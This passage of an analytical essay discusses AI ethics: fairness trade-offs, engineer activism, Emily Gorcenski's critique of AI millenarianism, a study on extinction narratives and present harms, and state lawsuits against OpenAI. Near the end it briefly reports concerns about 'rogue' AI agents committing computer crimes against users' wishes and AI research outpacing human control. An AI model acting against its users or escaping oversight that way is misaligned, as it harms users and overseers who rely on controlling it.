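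The benefits service has the same problem. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 qualify in the first and 500 in the second. In both groups, the model wrongly refuses 5% of those who qualify and wrongly approves 10% of those who don't. In the first group it refuses 40 people wrongly and 180 rightly, so 18% of refusals are mistakes. In the second it refuses 25 wrongly and 450 rightly, so only 5% are. A refusal is therefore much less trustworthy in the first group, even though the error rates are equal. An engineer who fully accepts a duty to the public still has to choose between leaving the error rates unequal and leaving refusals less trustworthy for one group.

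Employers and clients also limit engineers' choices. *Beyond technical fixes* (Weaver, 2026), a doctoral thesis submitted at Glasgow in September 2025, draws on semi-structured interviews with working data scientists. The challenges it covers include unethical requests from clients and feeling unprepared for ethical problems. Weaver sorts the answers about who should look after ethics into the organisation, the individual and a mixture of both. Such interviews can show which pressures exist but not how common they are. Weaver concludes that personal virtue and professional codes are not enough to deal with structural harm, and wants data scientists to also learn about politics and power. Fong-Jones and Gorcenski similarly warned in 2020 that companies too often use codes "to excuse bad behavior".

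A talk also has to reach the people who build the systems. In *Data Tornadoes*, Bull describes how DrivenData, which he co-founded, created an ethics checklist called Deon and promoted it through talks and workshops for data scientists. This plan relied on a fairly small community of specialists. Language models then let any software engineer build an AI product by paying for access to someone else's model, and Bull argues that this wider group is not attuned to the risks. He now thinks that "the only path forward is not practitioner-led", and calls for company policies, watchdogs, expert journalists and regulation strong enough for lawyers to hold engineers back.

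Bull's only figure for this shift is a rough guess that "probably hundreds" of AI start-ups a day begin with no knowledge of machine learning. His point about reach is still persuasive, and it applies to a conference talk as much as to a checklist. It is a weaker objection to the duty itself, because Fong-Jones and Gorcenski addressed engineers of all kinds. Someone who connects a benefits form to a language model is as responsible for refused claims as a specialist would be, although that duty protects nobody if the person doesn't know about it.

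### Collective action

The best reply to these doubts is that engineers can act together. In the 2019 interview, Fong-Jones conceded that a full-time employee has little direct say over a company's choices "aside from striking or walking out". Whistleblowing is a weak alternative, according to the 2020 slides, because the law generally protects only people who report illegal acts, and a harmful product may be legal. Engineers acting together have more leverage because they are expensive to replace. The slides suggest a petition with one clear demand and treat signatures from 5% of employees as a credible threat.

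Some evidence suggests that this works. Weaver mentions the thousands of Google employees who protested in 2018 against the company's work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video imagery. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Waging Nonviolence (2022) attributes the force of such campaigns at Google mainly to the employees' power as workers, even though their demands were ethical. But in 2025 Google dropped the pledge against AI weapons that it had adopted after the protest. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies have since signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI.

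In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A day after publication, the number had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories worry mainly about the speculative risk that AI doing AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it, whereas *SRE for Good* was about services that harm people while working as specified.

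The relationship with employers is also different. The letter was not a protest against management, since those who signed it include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. That is a good reason for collective action across an industry, but the letter does not commit anyone to refuse work on a harmful product.

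Most engineers have less influence than either group. If six people at a contractor run the benefits service, one signature passes the 5% threshold, and the department can replace all six by hiring another contractor. A legal right to have a caseworker decide their claims again would protect the 200 applicants better.

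## Harms from deployed systems and predictions about future AI

*SRE for Good* was about services already running, and none of Gorcenski's abstracts mentions speculative risk. Her explicit criticism of predictions about future AI is in her essay *Making God*, which she posted on her website on 25 November 2023, a few days after OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had fired.

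In the essay, Gorcenski writes that she had spoken about some of the social risks of technology over the years but had "mostly retired from that work". She doesn't name the talks.

### A religious history of AI

Gorcenski's main claim is that high technology has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian cult". Millenarian movements expect a sudden transformation of the world, usually with salvation for believers. Her argument is historical, and much of it draws on *The Religion of Technology* by the historian David Noble.

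In this account, early medieval Christians thought technology had nothing to do with reaching God. Later ones came to see command over nature as God's will. In America the idea became manifest destiny, the belief that God meant the United States to spread across the continent, and railways and bridges seemed to confirm it. By the middle of the twentieth century, people still lacked one power over nature, the ability to create life. The mathematician John von Neumann looked for a theory of how to do so in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The American military, afraid of the next war, paid for early research on AI.

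The Pentagon's research agency spent five years in the 1970s on software to understand speech, but the project missed its goals. In Britain, the Lighthill Report of 1973 found that no part of AI research had produced the major impact researchers had promised. Funding collapsed, in what researchers call an AI winter. A second winter followed the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

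Gorcenski is most interested in the believers' response, which was to promise more. By the late 1980s some had moved on from artificial intelligence to artificial life, and the writer Rudy Rucker declared it humanity's "manifest destiny" to pass life and intelligence on to computers. Others took up the Singularity, the idea that accelerating technological progress will take people beyond the limits of their bodies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected this by the 2040s. Gorcenski calls such forecasts "faith-based prognostication".

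### Manipulation through data

Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, became practical for many more uses around 2012. Companies made money using them for product recommendations and forecasts, but Gorcenski writes that "the real impact came by manipulating people directly". Her examples are Facebook's part in the Rohingya genocide and Cambridge Analytica's influence on Western elections, which she says she doesn't need to go over again. The evidence is much stronger for Facebook's part than for Cambridge Analytica's influence.

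In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported the next year that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and the company admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Nobody knows how much of the killing would have happened without Facebook.

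Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of them only because a friend had taken a personality quiz. That was a serious breach of privacy, but its effect on elections is doubtful. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common methods, and that some of its staff doubted that its predictions were reliable.

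Gorcenski also writes that the American far right learned to manipulate the algorithms that decide what people see on social media. She says its liberal opponents tried to win the argument, which "only made the problem worse". She doesn't explain how, but one possible mechanism is an algorithm designed to treat every reply as a sign of interest. Such an algorithm would spread a racist post further if 500 people replied to refute it than if 50 replied to praise it.

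### Generative AI and longtermism

The last part of the essay covers the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Gorcenski sees it as part of a larger project to build a digital afterlife. The metaverse (a shared virtual world) would be the place, cryptocurrency its economy and generative AI the source of its minds. She had already concluded that "there is no other functional explanation" for the metaverse, but an obvious alternative is that Facebook's parent company hoped to own the next big platform and make money from it.

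She was more measured about ChatGPT itself, which she called "frighteningly good". She criticized the philosophy around it, above all longtermism. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so we should prioritize protecting their prospects. Gorcenski objects that this makes any injustice today look trivial by comparison.

She also accuses AI industry leaders of promoting superintelligent AI as imminent while offering to support rules against dangerous versions of it. In her view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was not close, so they gave up almost nothing by making the offer. Meanwhile, it drew regulators away from "the real concerns" of mass unemployment, damage to education, encoded injustice and misinformation.

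Mass unemployment doesn't fit well on that list, because in November 2023 it was a prediction that probably required better systems than those on sale. Gorcenski therefore objects more to talk of extinction and salvation than to prediction in general.

She also groups together people who disagree. In her account longtermists want to hurry towards the Singularity, but many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gorcenski's own example of an extremist, the investor Marc Andreessen, illustrates the difference. She notes that his "techno-optimist" manifesto treats tech ethics and social responsibility as enemies, and it also lists "existential risk" as one.

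The essay contains few remedies. Gorcenski thinks data science has good and even humanitarian uses, and hopes that when the bubble bursts people can "immunize" themselves against whatever comes next. She doesn't expect to persuade anyone inside the industry. She writes that many of the ethicists' arguments had "grown stale" because appeals to decency fail against opponents who don't intend to act decently. This view is bleaker than the one in *SRE for Good*, which appealed to engineers' sense of duty.

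In *AI Without Dystopia*, a keynote given at PyData Amsterdam ten weeks before the essay, Jarmul (2023) also aimed to move away from talk of "AI Doom", according to the abstract. But she planned to spend the time on alternatives, such as machine learning that communities run together, privacy and choice for users, and a say for aid organisations in what researchers work on.

### Ethics beyond biased data

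Gorcenski had been more practical eight months before the essay, when Corey Quinn interviewed her for Screaming in the Cloud's *The Realities of Working in Data with Emily Gorcenski* (2023). She said the discussion of ethics had to get far beyond biased training data. "Everyone knows that by now", she said, and the people who don't know don't care.

One of her examples was data labellers for AI companies, who look at "some of the most horrific content you've ever seen" for $1.35 an hour. *Time* magazine had reported that January that Kenyan workers labelling text for OpenAI took home a similar amount, between $1.32 and $2 an hour. This harm occurs before anyone uses the finished system, so testing the model's outputs would not reveal it.

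She also said that the industry had built itself on text and images taken without their creators' permission. She didn't want to abolish the right to make new work out of old, but thought the law had not allowed for scale. The law was written for a person who parodies a picture, and nobody can make five million parodies by hand. A painter who loses little when one admirer imitates her style could lose her living if a program produces thousands of imitations a day, even if each is as innocent as the admirer's.

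Quinn argued that the industry can't regulate itself where data could ruin lives. He had once worked at Grindr, a dating app for gay men, where a leak could have gotten people killed. Gorcenski agreed that exposure could mean prison in some countries, but was cautious about regulation as the remedy. In the Screaming in the Cloud transcript, she calls it "possibly one way" to help and says companies also need to build cultural values into how they use the technology. She did not oppose the technology itself, and counted it a net benefit that ChatGPT had written a letter to the Berlin immigration office for her.

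### What a resemblance to religion can prove

Many people besides Gorcenski made the comparison with religion. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* in 2023 quoted critics who thought that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". In *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, Labowe-Stoll gives an account much like Gorcenski's and concludes that utopians and doomsayers both neglect present harm.

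One of Labowe-Stoll's examples shows the limits of the argument. George Boole, whose algebra underlies every digital computer, believed that his mathematics would reveal the mind of God, but the algebra works regardless of his religious motive. Similarly, a religious tone doesn't make a forecast about AI false, so someone who wants to know whether AI could become dangerous has to look at what AI can do.

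The comparison is more useful as a warning about whom to trust. If people would keep predicting superintelligence whatever happened, their confidence gives an outsider little reason to believe them. Gorcenski describes failed forecasts followed by bolder ones, which is reasonable evidence that they do this. Her evidence from OpenAI is weaker. A friend who had escaped a Christian cult suggested asking whether the leader is replaceable, and Gorcenski points out that most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. But those employees also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion.

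### The record of failure since 2023

The essay's second conclusion, also drawn from the history of failure, is that the latest promises will fail too. That argument has become much less convincing. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took forty years and mathematics took longer, but the mathematical results now go far beyond what they predicted.

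OpenAI set a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on a single day in October 2026. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). For 42% of the problems, the company included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It withdrew three of the proofs within days. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with help from internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

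None of this makes Kurzweil right about the 2040s, since a proof about prime numbers has no bearing on whether people can live without bodies. But nobody could now credibly repeat the Lighthill Report's verdict, and the claim that AGI is not close needs a better argument than past disappointment. Gorcenski's charge of hypocrisy is also harder to sustain, because a company gives up little by promising not to build something dangerous that is a century away, but could give up a great deal if its next model might be that thing. Even a small chance of catastrophe would deserve attention, just as a team using FMEA shouldn't ignore a high severity score because the occurrence score is low.

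### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Gorcenski's claim about distraction doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

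The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the headlines about existential threats compared with no headlines.

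| What participants rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

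An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. If talk of extinction distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and didn't reappear in the larger third study. The paper's title is still a little too strong, because a lack of consistent evidence for an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

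The design also limits what the experiments can show. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years. They came from a paid online panel that was balanced for ideology and gender but was not a random sample of the population. Most importantly, a participant can score both kinds of risk at 9 out of 10, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them.

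The results do count against another of Gorcenski's claims, that the public worries "more about human extinction and less about programmed social inequality". In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that nearer problems, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. The prospect of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure.

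Her complaint, however, was mainly about regulators, and experiments on members of the public can't settle whether she was right about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions several of them. Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, for example, but ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about systems that don't exist and play down current harms.

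### Present harm in court

American state governments are still concerned with present harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate courts on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

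No court has ruled on these allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Whatever the courts decide, the suits are about a deployed system and people who have already used it. Solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help a teenager whom a chatbot has encouraged to die. Gorcenski's case for focusing on present harm is as strong now as when she wrote the essay.

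The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and that failure supports her suspicion of promises about the future. They probably mean the July 2023 pledge to spend a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then on controlling superintelligent AI.

The suits also show how quickly a speculative risk can become a present one. In 2023, an AI agent committing computer crimes against its user's wishes was mostly a prediction. The states now list "rogue" agents among their concerns and, as Bernard and Hendrix note, cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.
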